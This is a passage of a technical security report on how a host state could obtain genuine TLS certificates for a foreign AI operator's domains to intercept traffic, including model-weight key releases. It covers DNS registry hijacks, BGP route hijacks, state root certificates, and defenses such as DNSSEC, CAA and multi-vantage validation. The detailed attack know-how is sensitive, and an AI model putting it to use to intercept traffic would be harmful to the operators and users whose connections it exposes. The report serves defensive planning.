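Seven of the 12 were wildcard certificates, which cover every name directly below a domain, so one for google.sl also covers mail.google.sl. The times fit iTnews's finding that most certificates in each attack appeared within about 90 minutes. Revocation was much slower, taking from 34 hours to more than six days after a certificate entered the logs. Let's Encrypt revoked the two Ghanaian certificates a day before the attackers obtained any for .as. Somebody had evidently noticed the first attack by then, but that didn't prevent the third.

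Google blocked the certificates for its own domains in Chrome and worked with the CAs to revoke them. It then found signs of other victims in the logs, including leading global brands, and blocked those certificates too. Google didn't name these organizations, according to *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026). It warned that it might have missed some affected domains and that its measures don't reliably protect people who use other browsers. The limited protection outside Chrome matters for an AI service because much of its traffic comes from customers' programs, which don't use Chrome's blocklist.

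Fadda still described the attackers as unknown on October 12. They attacked the registries two or three days apart and obtained most of the certificates quickly each time, which suggests they had prepared a routine. Once a registry restores its records, an outsider who holds a certificate loses the easiest way to bring visitors to a false site. But a host state's carriers can still redirect traffic within its territory, so the state could keep using such a certificate until it expired or the customer's software detected that the CA had revoked it.

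### Togo and the campaigns against governments

Attackers had done much the same to Togo's registry in 2017. On November 4, Cater (2017) reported in *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt*, a post to a Mozilla mailing list, that Firefox had begun rejecting many recent certificates for .tg names, including google.tg. Mozilla later concluded that attackers had pointed some domains to name servers they controlled between October 25 and November 10.

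The CA Comodo had been rejecting requests for names under gouv.tg, which the Togolese government uses. On October 25 it issued certificates for 31 of them, and the total reached about 170. Robin Alden of Comodo wrote that this might support the idea of a compromised registry, but could also mean that the government was setting up websites. Even with Comodo's own records, he found it "hard to tell" which was the case.

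The registry's technical manager, CAFE Informatique & Télécommunications, eventually confirmed the attack to Let's Encrypt. It said a flaw in front-end software had let the attackers into the registry database.

Two campaigns in 2018 and 2019 targeted government domains instead of famous brands. Cisco Talos discovered the first, DNSpionage, in late 2018. According to the conference paper *DNS on fire* (2019), the attackers targeted government bodies in Lebanon and the UAE with fake job websites and malicious documents, and used DNS to redirect traffic to their own servers. Using historical DNS data, Krebs on Security (2019) found that in the last months of 2018 the attackers compromised DNS infrastructure used by more than 50 companies and agencies in at least ten countries. The hijacked names included mail.gov.ae, which handled email for UAE government offices. A host state can therefore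 be a victim of these methods, so an operator that trusts the government of H also has to consider how well H protects its DNS.

According to Google Cloud, the attackers sometimes ran a DNS server that returned a false address for the victim's mail server but looked up unrelated names correctly. Users had little reason to notice. The second campaign, Sea Turtle, also pointed victims' domain names to malicious servers to collect passwords. Talos judged with high confidence that it was a separate operation, according to TechRadar's *Sea Turtle hacking group goes after government domains*.

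Akiwate and colleagues later searched for victims of such attacks in data from January 2017 to March 2021. They reasoned that an impostor's server has to present a certificate, which internet-wide scans can record. In April 2019, for example, scans normally found mail.kyvernisi.gr, a Greek government mail server, on a network in Greece with a certificate from DigiCert. One weekly scan also found the name on a server in the Netherlands, with a certificate from Let's Encrypt.

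Akiwate and colleagues used weekly scans to map more than 22 million domains and shortlisted 8,143 with suspicious, short-lived servers. They checked these against certificate logs and historical DNS records, and examined 1,256 by hand. They concluded that attackers had hijacked 41 domains and targeted another 24 without a confirmed hijack. Most belonged to sensitive government agencies. The list covered almost all the victims that security firms had named in 2019, and some that nobody had reported, such as four Kyrgyz government domains, one of them the foreign ministry's. The researchers described their total as a lower bound, "perhaps a severe one", because weekly scans can miss a server that is online for only a few hours.

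### What a state could order

In most of these cases, attackers had to break into a registry or a registrar (the company through which owners register domains and update their records). A government that runs its country's registry can make the same change by instructing the registry's staff. A government that only regulates the registry may be able to order the change or threaten the registry's right to operate.

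Many governments have such a position. The *ccNSO update* (2026) from ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system worldwide, counts 60 managers of African country-code domains, including those in non-Latin scripts, and lists 23 as directly government related, 10 as academic and 27 as private. A private manager still has to obey the law where it operates. In Togo, CAFE Informatique answered questions about the attack with the agreement of ART&P, the state regulator, which was the domain's administrative manager.

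Registries under American jurisdiction are also subject to legal orders. In July 2026, members of a mailing list for North American network operators discussed a domain takedown. Conrad (2026), in *New DNS vulnerability*, explained that the change was made at Verisign, the registry for .com, so moving the domain to a foreign registrar wouldn't have helped. To avoid such an order, the owner would need a top-level domain whose registry is outside the United States (Conrad counts .as among the American ones), and would then be subject to the law of that registry's country. An American developer that uses .com for its AI facility abroad therefore gives the host state's registry no power over its names, and it is already subject to American courts. A European developer that uses .com adds the United States to the states that can change its records.

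None of these cases shows a government ordering its registry to impersonate a foreign company. But the takedown shows that a registry can remove a domain under legal authority, and the hijacks show that changing registry records is enough to get a certificate. A registry redirects a domain through the same database it uses to remove one, so ordering a redirection would be more a political step than a technical one.

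A state caught misusing its registry could lose new certificates for its banks and ministries as well as for the domain it attacked. When the .tg attack came to light, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for all .tg domains on November 1, and Comodo followed on November 4. Let's Encrypt had complained that it had no evidence of a fix from anyone who ran the registry. It resumed issuance on November 15, after CAFE Informatique had confirmed the attack and said it had fixed the problem. A state that had ordered the change itself could also blame an attack and say it had fixed the problem, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

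### What DNSSEC can detect

With DNSSEC, a domain owner signs its DNS records with a private key, and the registry publishes a fingerprint of the matching public key in a DS record. The registry signs that record with its own key, whose fingerprint is in the root zone. A resolver that validates DNSSEC checks this chain from the root down and rejects any answer that fails.

If the developer has signed its domain, a carrier in H can't forge an answer that a validating resolver will accept, because it doesn't have the private key. The resolver returns an error when it receives a forged answer, so the state can still make the lookup fail. Signing doesn't protect the hall if it relies on a resolver in H and does no checking of its own, because that resolver can report a false answer as valid.

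DNSSEC offers much less protection against the registry, which can replace the DS record along with the NS records. The state's name servers then sign false answers with a key that the registry vouches for, so the chain of trust is valid. The registry can also delete the DS record, which makes the domain appear never to have used DNSSEC. Akiwate and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the hijacks they studied, in which attackers had often taken over the authority that updates DNS records and their signatures. But DNSSEC confines this power to the registry's own domain ending, so H's registry can't vouch for a key belonging to developer.com.

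A registry can remove DNSSEC protection from all the domains under a country's ending, as Albania's did after a mistake in 2026. On July 3, the Albanian communications authority, which runs .al, made an error while changing its signing key, according to Cloudflare (2026). Validating resolvers began to reject answers for .al domains. Cloudflare couldn't reach the authority, partly because the authority's contact addresses were under .al, so it temporarily suspended validation for .al on its public resolver, as it had for Germany's .de two months earlier. Later that day the authority removed its DS record from the root zone, which got the websites working again but left every .al domain without DNSSEC. The authority had not restored the record when Cloudflare published its account.

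Until recently, a CA could ignore DNSSEC even if a domain owner had set it up. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, changed this with *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025). Since March 15, 2026, CAs have had to validate DNSSEC, where it is present, when they check control of a domain or look up which CAs may issue certificates for it. In August 2026, *Ballot SC100* (2026) clarified that the requirement applies only to a CA's main vantage point, not to the remote ones from which it repeats its checks. According to the 2025 ballot, few of the domains that appear in certificates use DNSSEC.

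A real attack tested the rule within five weeks. eth.limo runs a web gateway to sites with names on the Ethereum blockchain. On the evening of April 17, an attacker impersonated a member of its team and got into its account at the domain company EasyDNS, according to eth.limo's post-mortem (2026). At 02:23 Eastern time the next morning, the attacker switched the domain to new name servers. EasyDNS restored the team's access and reversed the changes at 07:49.

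Resolvers that validated DNSSEC returned errors, because they still had eth.limo's genuine DS record in their caches and the attacker didn't have the matching key. Resolvers that didn't validate followed the attacker's records. eth.limo believes the attacker obtained no certificates, since the lookups a CA has to make would have failed. Birge-Lee (2026) argued in *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack* that before the ballot required CAs to validate DNSSEC, an attacker could easily have found one that didn't. With a valid certificate, the attacker might also have stayed hidden longer, because downtime alerts woke the eth.limo team. Birge-Lee wrote the original draft of the ballot and so has an interest in its success, but the technical argument is sound.

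The cached records are only part of the explanation. As Bortzmeyer (2026) remarked in *Hijacking of eth.limo*, the hijacker could also have changed the DS record but forgot. The genuine record was still at the registry, so resolvers whose cached copies expired could fetch it again. A registry acting on a state's orders would be unlikely to forget to change the DS record. Resolvers with the old record would reject the false answers until their copies expired, usually within hours or a day. A CA that hadn't looked up the domain recently would have no old copy and would see a valid chain leading to the state's key.

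### What encrypted DNS adds

DNS over TLS and DNS over HTTPS encrypt the connection between a machine and its resolver. A carrier in between can't read the query or change the answer, and the resolver has to prove its identity with a certificate. But the protection ends at the resolver, which usually sends its own queries to registries and name servers unencrypted. Encryption doesn't help if the resolver gives false answers or the registry has supplied it with false records.

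A carrier can also block encrypted DNS. DNS over TLS has its own port, so one filtering rule can stop it. DNS over HTTPS looks like ordinary web traffic, so a carrier has to block known resolvers by name or address. Russia began blocking encrypted DNS in 2026. Ordinary users who lose access to it may have to go back to resolvers that the state can control or impersonate.

An AI operator can run a private resolver at home and reach it through its own encrypted tunnel, or it can write the key server's address into the hall's configuration and skip the lookup. The state can then no longer change that address through DNS, although a carrier can still misroute packets sent to it. Neither option works for customers, because their software finds the service by its public name and so depends on the registry for that name's ending.

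## Obtaining a genuine certificate by controlling the network

The attackers who broke into three registries in September 2026 got their certificates by changing DNS records. A carrier or hosting company may not need to change them, because CAs' other common test of domain control depends on where packets go.

### What a domain check proves

Both common forms of domain validation, the website test and the DNS test, rely on the network being trustworthy. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, which publicly trusted CAs must follow, let a CA fetch the file for the website test over unencrypted HTTP. Anyone who receives the CA's request at the right address can return the right file. A participant in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs* explained that "control" here means only the ability to change a domain's DNS or to answer at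 the address it points to. Internet providers and governments can often do one or the other.

The resulting certificate is genuine, so browsers show no warning. Since March 2026, a CA may reuse a completed domain check for up to 200 days when it issues further certificates. An attacker who held a route for a few minutes could therefore keep renewing the certificate for more than six months at a CA that uses the full allowance. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 10 days in March 2029.

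Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues at Princeton University first obtained certificates from leading CAs through false BGP routes in 2018. Their paper, *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP*, also examined the domains in 1.8 million certificates. About 72 percent were in address blocks larger than a /24, so a network anywhere in the world could have captured their traffic by announcing a more specific route. When the attacker had to announce a block of the same size as the real one, an average of 70 percent of networks could still have succeeded against a given domain. That share is high because the attacker needs to fool only one of many CAs.

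Instead of hijacking the web server's address, an attacker can hijack the address of a name server that the CA consults, or the address of the CA itself, and replace the real server's reply on its way back. Name servers therefore need the same protection against hijacks as the server that releases the hall's keys.

### jabber.ru, 2023

jabber.ru is the largest Russian service for XMPP, an open messaging protocol also known as Jabber. Its administrators had moved it to Germany because of the risk of state surveillance in Russia, according to The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate*. In 2023 it ran on a dedicated server at the hosting company Hetzner, and two virtual servers at another host, Linode, offered an alternative way in.

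On October 16, 2023, an administrator connected to a Russian XMPP service and got a message that its certificate had expired, although all the certificates on the server were current. ValdikSS, a pseudonymous anti-censorship researcher who took part in the investigation that followed, described it in *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (2023).

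The expired certificate belonged to a key that had never been on the server. It appeared only on port 5222, where clients connect in plain text and then switch to encryption. Port 5223, which uses encryption from the start, presented the correct certificate. Packets reached the server on port 5222 with different source ports and sequence numbers from those the clients had sent, and their hop counters showed they had crossed no routers. A machine close to the server was evidently ending each user's connection and opening its own connection to the server.

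The investigators checked logs, file dates, running processes and a dump of the server's kernel memory and found no sign of a break-in, only that the Hetzner server had lost its network link for 19 seconds on July 18. At Linode, the affected machines connected to a gateway whose hardware address matched no known manufacturer, whereas an ordinary Linode machine connected to a Cisco router. From outside, port 5222 on one Linode server was 13 hops away, one fewer than its other ports, because an extra machine in front of the server was answering connections to port 5222 itself and passing all other traffic on to the server.

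The public certificate logs contained six Let's Encrypt certificates that the administrators had not requested. One was dated April 18, two April 25, two July 18 and one October 13. On July 21, an outside scanner had recorded the Linode servers presenting one of the April 25 certificates. That confirms 90 days of interception, up to about October 19. If the interception began with the first certificate, it lasted six months.

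The attacker probably got the false certificates by answering Let's Encrypt's web requests from the machine in front of the servers, without ever controlling the DNS. The real certificates were wildcards, but none of the false ones were, and the CA/Browser Forum's rules allow wildcards after a DNS test but not after a website test. By contrast, most of the Google and YouTube certificates from the 2026 registry hijacks were wildcards. The two certificates of April 25 each covered both jabber.ru, which pointed to Hetzner, and xmpp.ru, which pointed to Linode. If the names pointed to the same places in April, the attacker could already answer requests inside both networks by then, which makes the longer estimate more plausible.

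The attacker could act as any user who connected, without knowing the password. They could download the user's contact list and stored messages, and send or alter messages. End-to-end encryption protected only people who had verified each other's keys. XMPP's channel binding feature ties a login to one TLS session, which exposes an interceptor even if its certificate is valid, but jabber.ru had not turned it on.

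The attacker renewed the xmpp.ru certificate on October 13 but not the one for jabber.ru, and that oversight exposed the operation. Interception stopped soon after the investigators began testing and wrote to both hosts on October 18.

ValdikSS believed that German police had ordered Hetzner and Linode to set up the interception. Hetzner, Linode and Germany's domestic intelligence agency had not answered The Record's questions by the time it published. Snikket's *On the jabber.ru MITM attack*, written by XMPP developers, says it was unclear who had done it or why. The malware researcher Vesselin Bontchev, commenting on Schneier on Security's *Messaging Service Wiretap Discovered through Expired TLS Cert* (2023), thought an intrusion was much more likely. Bontchev argued that police with a court order would have made the host hand over the private key or create a new certificate instead of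 using Let's Encrypt.

That argument is weak. The customer of a dedicated server normally creates the private key, so the host has no copy to hand over, and a hosting company can't sign certificates that browsers trust. Police who wanted to act without the customer knowing would also have needed a certificate from a public CA. The intrusion theory also requires someone to have reconfigured two companies' networks around one customer for at least three months without either company noticing. An order to the hosts is the better explanation, but nobody has produced such an order. Whoever was responsible had the same position on the network path to the servers that a host state's carriers have on the path to an AI facility.

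### The Virtualizor hijack, August 2026

Softaculous, which makes the virtual machine management software Virtualizor, also keeps servers at Hetzner, but this time the attacker worked from outside Hetzner's network. At 20:57 UTC on August 28, 2026, a small hosting network called NexonHost began announcing 162.55.80.0/24, a block that included Softaculous's update and billing servers. Hetzner announced only the surrounding /16, so no other route to those servers was as specific. The new route's path ended in Hetzner's AS number, and Hetzner's routing record allowed blocks as small as a /24, so the route passed origin validation.

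Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, thinks the attacker either compromised NexonHost or was a customer who exploited gaps in its security. A 2022 attack on the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange KLAYswap worked the same way, using a hijack first to get a certificate and then to serve malicious code to users.

Let's Encrypt's checks followed the false route, and the attacker received a certificate for 26 domain names, including Virtualizor's download server. When a customer's machine requested an update over a diverted route, the attacker's server presented the valid certificate and delivered a malicious package. The update program installed it because it did not check packages for a signature. According to Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), this affected a small number of machines. The company can't list them because the diverted requests never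 reached its logs.

Virtualizor measured the hijack with data from 368 networks that report their routes to a public archive. While the route was spreading, a median of 266 of them (72 percent) sent the block's traffic to the attacker. The average over the whole 33 hours was only about 28 percent because the route kept disappearing and returning.

After repeated complaints from Softaculous, Hetzner announced the /24 itself on the morning of August 29. The number of diverted networks fell from 211 at 08:40 to 13 at 08:50 and none at 09:00. Hetzner withdrew its announcement in the afternoon. At about 20:00 the hijacker returned for another ten hours.

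This attacker needed the false route first to obtain the certificate and then to reach customers, and the second purpose explains why the hijack lasted so long. A host state attacking a facility on its own soil needs a public hijack only to obtain the certificate, because its carriers already handle the facility's update requests. It could attack the domain of any supplier whose software the facility installs, so the operator depends on how carefully its suppliers protect their routes and on whether they sign their updates.

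### Checking from several places

The main defense against such hijacks is multi-perspective validation, in which the CA repeats its check from several distant networks and refuses the certificate if too many of them get a different result. Let's Encrypt has done this since February 2020. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, by Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, describes the deployment. The attackers in the jabber.ru and Virtualizor cases both got past this defense, since they obtained their certificates from Let's Encrypt after that date.

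The rules now require every publicly trusted CA to do the same. A CA has one main vantage point and several remote ones, each at least 500 kilometers from the others. If it uses between two and five remote vantage points, one of them may disagree with the main one. The requirement has grown in steps:

| From | Remote vantage points required | If too many disagree |
|---|---|---|
| March 15, 2025 | 2 | The CA may still issue |
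| September 15, 2025 | 2 | The CA must refuse |
| March 15, 2026 | 3, with agreeing ones in at least two world regions | The CA must refuse |
| June 15, 2026 | 4, same regional rule | The CA must refuse |
| December 15, 2026 | 5, same regional rule | The CA must refuse |

Suppose a carrier in H announces the developer's home /24, and the developer already announces the same /24. The two routes compete, and perhaps 30 percent of networks choose the false one. Against a CA with a single vantage point, the attacker succeeds three times in ten. Under the rule in force since June 2026, the attacker has to capture the main vantage point and at least three of the four remote ones. If each has an independent 30 percent chance of choosing the false route, the attacker's chance is

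0.3 × (0.3⁴ + 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7) ≈ 2.5 percent.

The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Share of networks that choose the false route | One vantage point | 4 remote, 1 may disagree | 5 remote, 1 may disagree | 6 remote, 2 may disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 16% | 9% | 17% |
| 72% | 72% | 49% | 41% | 56% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

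These are rough numbers, because real vantage points are fixed and their routes are related. An attacker who fails at one CA can try another, and the rules set no limit on how often a CA may retry a failed check. Still, they show that the method works well against a hijack that reaches only part of the internet. (They also reveal an oddity in the rules. A CA with six remote vantage points may ignore two disagreements, so it is easier to fool than one with five.)

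The third row corresponds to the Virtualizor hijack while the route was spreading. Even on these assumptions, the attacker had about an even chance at each attempt and about 22 hours to keep trying. The attacker's real odds were probably better, since vantage points tend to be in well-connected networks, which a widespread route is likely to reach. Madory concluded that the attacker had controlled the whole quorum, because there was no legitimate /24 route to make the vantage points disagree.

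CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) introduced the rule to make hijacks with equally specific routes harder. It describes routing defenses such as RPKI as the remedy for global hijacks, but Hetzner's loose record had made RPKI ineffective against this one. Madory argues that a strict record would have kept the route from spreading so far, and the vantage points could then have blocked the certificate. This is likely but not certain, because the rules recommend but don't require that the networks serving the vantage points reject routes that conflict with RPKI records.

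In the jabber.ru case, the last row of the table, requests to the service's address from Frankfurt, Singapore or São Paulo would all have ended at the machine in front of the server. Today's four remote vantage points would therefore all have agreed with the main one. So would the five used from December 15, and adding more would not change the result.

The same is true of any name that leads to an AI hall in H, unless the hall has a link that avoids H's carriers. The vantage points protect the developer's servers at home, because H's carriers would have to compete with a true route to attract their traffic. This protection requires the operator to make sure that no more specific route can spread, which Hetzner had not done.

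### Restricting who may issue, and how

A domain owner can limit which CAs may issue certificates for the domain by publishing a Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) record in its DNS. Every publicly trusted CA must check for this record before issuing a certificate, and must refuse if the record names only other CAs. A record naming only Let's Encrypt would not have stopped either attacker, because both used Let's Encrypt, which jabber.ru also used for its own certificates.

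An extension closes this gap by letting the owner add to the record the number of one account at the CA and the validation methods the CA may use. Hugo Landau, who wrote the extension, argued in *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* that it would have prevented the jabber.ru certificates, based on what was known about the attack. The attacker could answer Let's Encrypt's web requests but did not hold the private key of jabber.ru's account. The same restriction should have stopped the Virtualizor attacker as long as Let's Encrypt received the genuine record.

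Let's Encrypt already enforces the extension. In the Let's Encrypt forum thread *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory*, a user described restricting a domain to one account and then requesting a certificate from another, which Let's Encrypt refused to issue. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC098v2* (2026) makes the extension binding on all CAs from March 15, 2027. Twenty-two of the 23 CAs that voted supported it, as did Apple, Google and Mozilla. Until then, a CA may ignore the account and method restrictions, but an operator can avoid this by naming only a CA that honors them.

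For a hall in H, limiting certificate issuance to one validation method is as useful as limiting it to one account. If the operator allows only the DNS test and keeps its name servers outside H, no checks enter H. A website test with five remote vantage points would send six, counting the main one. The operator should also request the hall's certificates from its home country, because if the renewal software runs in the hall, the account key is there too.

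DNSSEC is almost essential to CAA because a CA looks up the CAA record over the network, where an attacker on the path can forge or remove the answer. If the domain is unsigned, the attacker may only need to block the lookup. The rules let a CA treat a failed lookup as permission to issue if the cause is outside the CA's own systems and the CA has retried once. If an operator kept unsigned domains on name servers in H, H's carriers could therefore bypass its CAA policy by dropping packets. A failed lookup does not count as permission if the domain is signed.

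The registry can defeat all of these protections the same way it defeats DNSSEC, by replacing the domain's name servers and key. The state can then publish a CAA record naming its own account, and a CA that follows every rule will issue the certificate.

Landau notes that a changed signing key is harder to hide than a diverted connection, because resolvers store the keys and a regular check could detect the new one. But hardly anyone runs such checks, and there is no public log of DNSSEC keys. Landau advises spreading the domain registry, registrar, DNS host, CA and servers across countries that are unlikely to cooperate with each other. An AI operator can do most of this without moving the hall. If it registers its domains under a top-level domain that H doesn't run, and keeps its name servers and CA elsewhere, H can no longer use its control over packets to get a certificate from a CA that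 follows the rules. A CA that a government has ordered to break the rules can still ignore the record.

### Finding out afterward

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs of the certificates that CAs issue. A CA submits each certificate to a log and receives a signed promise that the log will include it within a set time, typically 24 hours. Chrome, Safari and some other browsers reject certificates that come without such promises. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates issued for their domains, or pay a monitoring service to alert them to new ones.

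Certificate Transparency logs do not stop a CA from issuing a certificate. In the jabber.ru case, the first unauthorized certificate dated from April 18, but the administrators did not check the logs until October. With monitoring, they could have known in April, three months before the first confirmed interception. The first wave of the Virtualizor attack lasted about 12 hours, so an alert that took a day to arrive would have come after it ended. An attacker who wants the key to a data hall's model weights may need only one connection.

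The alert also has to stand out from routine renewals. The false jabber.ru certificates came from the service's usual CA and had normal lifetimes, so an administrator glancing at a list of renewals could have missed them. An operator can avoid this by recording the public key of every certificate it requests and having software flag any certificate with an unrecorded key.

Sources disagree about how hard it would be to keep a forged certificate out of the logs. Landau pointed out in 2023 that the CA/Browser Forum's rules did not require logging, that some CAs would issue an unlogged certificate on request, and that most software other than browsers would accept one. Participants in the Let's Encrypt forum thread answered that an unlogged certificate is risky for an attacker. Browsers that check for a log's promise to include the certificate reject it, and crawlers such as Google's submit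 the certificates they find to the logs. If a log fails to include a certificate as promised, monitors can detect that, and the log loses its status.

Certificate logging protects an AI service less than it protects a website with millions of visitors, because many of the service's customers connect from their own programs, which seldom check for logging. A host state could also intercept only those connections, since the first message of a TLS connection often reveals which software sent it. Browsers and crawlers would then continue to receive the real certificate.

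Landau suggests regularly testing a service with the same software that customers use, connecting through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. This would catch careless interception, but not a state that targets a few chosen customers. On links where the operator controls both ends, it can also make its software refuse any certificate that lacks proof of logging.

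## State root certificates and state-influenced authorities

A state that controls a CA doesn't have to deceive another CA into issuing a certificate. Its own CA can sign one for keys.developer.example at any time, and every machine with that CA's root in its trust store will accept it. States have got their roots accepted, or tried to, in three ways. Kazakhstan told residents to install one. Several governments have run or influenced CAs that browsers and operating systems already trusted. The European Union passed a law that obliges browsers to recognize certificates from issuers its member states approve. These methods affect different machines, and an operator has different ways of avoiding them, but arguments about "government certificates" often treat them as the same.

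### Kazakhstan's root

*Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2020) traces the government's interception plan to November 2015, when Kazakhstan amended its communications law. The amendment required internet providers to use a "national security certificate" on all traffic to or from foreign destinations, so that the government could decrypt it. The state-owned Kazakhtelecom, the largest provider, announced that it would comply. The government also asked Mozilla to add the state's root to the Firefox browser's trust store, which would have spared Firefox users from having to install it themselves. Mozilla refused, citing incomplete audit reports and the risk that the government would use the root for interception. Several organizations sued, and the government dropped the plan.

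On July 17, 2019, Kazakhstan tried again without going through the browser makers. Internet providers told their customers to install a state root certificate called Qaznet Trust Network. One provider, Tele2, told customers by text message that the law required it on "every subscriber's device connected to the Internet" and warned that they could have trouble reaching some sites without it.

Equipment in Kazakhtelecom's network read the site's name in the unencrypted first message of each TLS connection. If the name was on a list, the equipment opened its own connection to the real server, copied the names from the server's certificate into a new one signed under the state's root certificate, and sent that to the user. A browser that held the root showed the usual padlock. Any other browser showed an error. Most of the affected sites used Strict Transport Security, which tells browsers never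 to connect without a valid certificate, so users couldn't click past the error. They had to install the root or lose access to Google and Facebook.

Sundara Raman and colleagues started measuring on July 20. They connected to google.com and facebook.com from two rented servers and 52 RIPE Atlas devices inside Kazakhstan. Only two of the devices got false certificates, and the paths from both ran through Kazakhtelecom.

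For a wider view, the researchers used Hyperquack, a tool that detects network interference by testing servers from abroad. Hyperquack requests a nonexistent site from a web server to record its normal reply, then requests a well-known site. The server hosts neither, so the replies should match. A different reply means that something on the path reacted to the name. Six of 82 Kazakh servers appeared to answer with a certificate signed under the state's root. The method worked because the equipment intercepted connections entering Kazakhstan as well as those leaving it.

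The team could therefore test on a much larger scale. Of the more than 200,000 reachable TLS servers in Kazakhstan, 6,736 had a valid certificate, which the interception required. On July 22 the researchers connected to all 6,736, naming Google or Facebook in the first message. They received false certificates when connecting to 459 servers (7.0 percent) from North America and to 1,598 (24 percent) from a rented server inside Kazakhstan. These percentages are shares of paths to servers, not of users affected. Every affected path ran through Kazakhtelecom. To locate the interception equipment, the researchers sent packets that expired after a set number of hops and noted the lowest number that still produced a false certificate. In 95 percent of cases the interception took place between the same four router addresses.

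The first test found 27 domain names that triggered interception, and a test of the 10,000 most popular sites raised the total to 37. Google owned 20 of them, Facebook seven and the Russian company Mail.Ru seven. Most were social media and messaging services, which suggests the certificate was meant for surveillance rather than for protecting people from fraud and hacking, as the government had said. The list also included dns.google.com, through which Google offered DNS lookups over HTTPS, so installing the root certificate weakened encrypted DNS.

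From July 23 the researchers repeated their connections every ten minutes. The interception stopped on the evening of July 26 and resumed four days later with new validity dates on the certificates, which suggests engineers were still adjusting the system. The government shut the system down on August 7, calling it a pilot and saying it would be used again if a threat arose. On August 21 Firefox and Chrome blocked the root, even for people who had installed it themselves.

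After browsers block one root, a state can create another, as Kazakhstan did in December 2020. On December 6 it told residents of the capital to install a new root as part of what it called a cybersecurity exercise, and it began intercepting traffic again. On December 18, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla blocked that root, 12 days after the interception began, compared with 35 days in 2019.

Interception continued in some form after that. OONI's *Kazakhstan* (2024) reports seven intermediate certificates, under four different roots, that were used to intercept connections to at least 14 domains. The data come from tests that volunteers ran on their own connections from 2021 to 2024. The same certificate appeared on 19 internet providers' networks, which OONI takes as a sign that the providers were coordinating. Their traffic may also have passed through shared equipment, as other providers'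 traffic passed through Kazakhtelecom's in 2019. In either case, changing carriers within Kazakhstan might not have helped a customer avoid interception.

### Russia's root

Russia created a state root certificate in March 2022 because sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine had led foreign certificate authorities (CAs) to stop serving some Russian banks and companies, whose websites would soon have shown certificate errors. The digital ministry set up its own CA and offered free certificates through the government's online services portal. Two Russian browsers, Yandex Browser and Atom, accepted the root. The main foreign browsers did not, so their users saw a warning on sites using the ministry's certificates unless they installed the root themselves.

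Kazakhstan could only push people to install its root certificate by threatening them with losing access to foreign sites, but Russians have an everyday reason to install theirs. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, moved its sites to state certificates later in 2022, which gives customers who bank online in Chrome a reason to install the root. The root's stated purpose was to keep Russian websites working, but a program that trusts it without restrictions accepts its signature for any name, including that of a foreign AI service. Yandex said its browser would accept state certificates only for a published list of sites, which limits the damage for as long as Yandex keeps the restriction.

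### Imposed roots and the five links

A root certificate that the state tells people to install has no effect on a machine whose owner doesn't install it. The operator decides which roots its servers trust, both in the data hall abroad and at home, so the state can't use an imposed root to read weights, key releases, software updates or logs in transit. It can still block those links, much as Kazakhstan blocked connections for users who refused its certificate.

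The state might order the operator to install the root. Tele2's message, taken literally, covered every connected device, including a server in a data center. Kazakhstan isn't known to have enforced the rule that way, but a host state could make installing the root a condition of an operating license. Many programs use the operating system's trust store, so a root added there would expose several links at once. Programs with their own list of accepted CAs would ignore it.

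Even if the operator complied, the state couldn't obtain the decryption key as long as the hall signed each session with its own private key. The home server may also recognize the interceptor. Sundara Raman and colleagues found that the Kazakh system's opening message to the real sites used a combination of protocol versions and encryption options that almost never occurs in normal traffic. They suggested that websites use this combination to warn their visitors. An AI operator is in a better position than a website because it knows exactly what its own machines send and can refuse everything else. But a careful state would copy the hall's opening message, so this check catches only crude equipment.

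Staff and customers in the host state are harder to protect. An engineer who lives there may have to install the root on a personal laptop. If the engineer then uses that laptop to administer the hall, the laptop will accept a false login page. The operator can prevent this by issuing its own laptops and allowing administration only from those. It cannot control customers' computers in the same way, so the state can intercept the traffic of any customer whose computer holds the root.

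Browser makers' blocks only partly protect these customers. Chrome normally takes certificates installed on the computer into account when it verifies a site, according to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and someone has to add an exception to block a particular root. If a customer's own program uses the operating system's trust store, it may still accept a root that the browser on the same computer rejects.

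### Authorities that software already trusts

A CA is publicly trusted if widely available software includes its root. The CA/Browser Forum notes that its rules bind CAs only once the suppliers of that software adopt and enforce them. In practice, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the most important lists of trusted CAs. If a state can use a CA on one of those lists, its targets don't have to install anything or click past a warning.

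DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, was on all the main lists of trusted CAs in 2011, when attackers broke in and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates. An internet provider in Iran used one of them, a wildcard for google.com, to intercept connections to Google. The attack was discovered because Chrome had a built-in list of the keys it would accept for Google's sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and the company went bankrupt. The Dutch state had no part in the attack and was a customer of DigiNotar. A host state with no trusted CA of its own can therefore still intercept connections by using a certificate fraudulently obtained from a CA in another country.

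Government CAs have also signed certificates for Google's domain names. In December 2013 Google traced several to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. A CA at the French Treasury had signed them for a device that inspected traffic on a private network. In July 2014 Google found others from India's National Informatics Centre, whose certificates Microsoft's trust store accepted. Indian officials said the center's issuing process had been compromised. Both times, Google restricted the government's CA in Chrome to names in its own country, such as those under .fr or gov.in. This restriction protects developer.com but not names under the host state's country-code domain, which is one more reason for an operator to avoid them.

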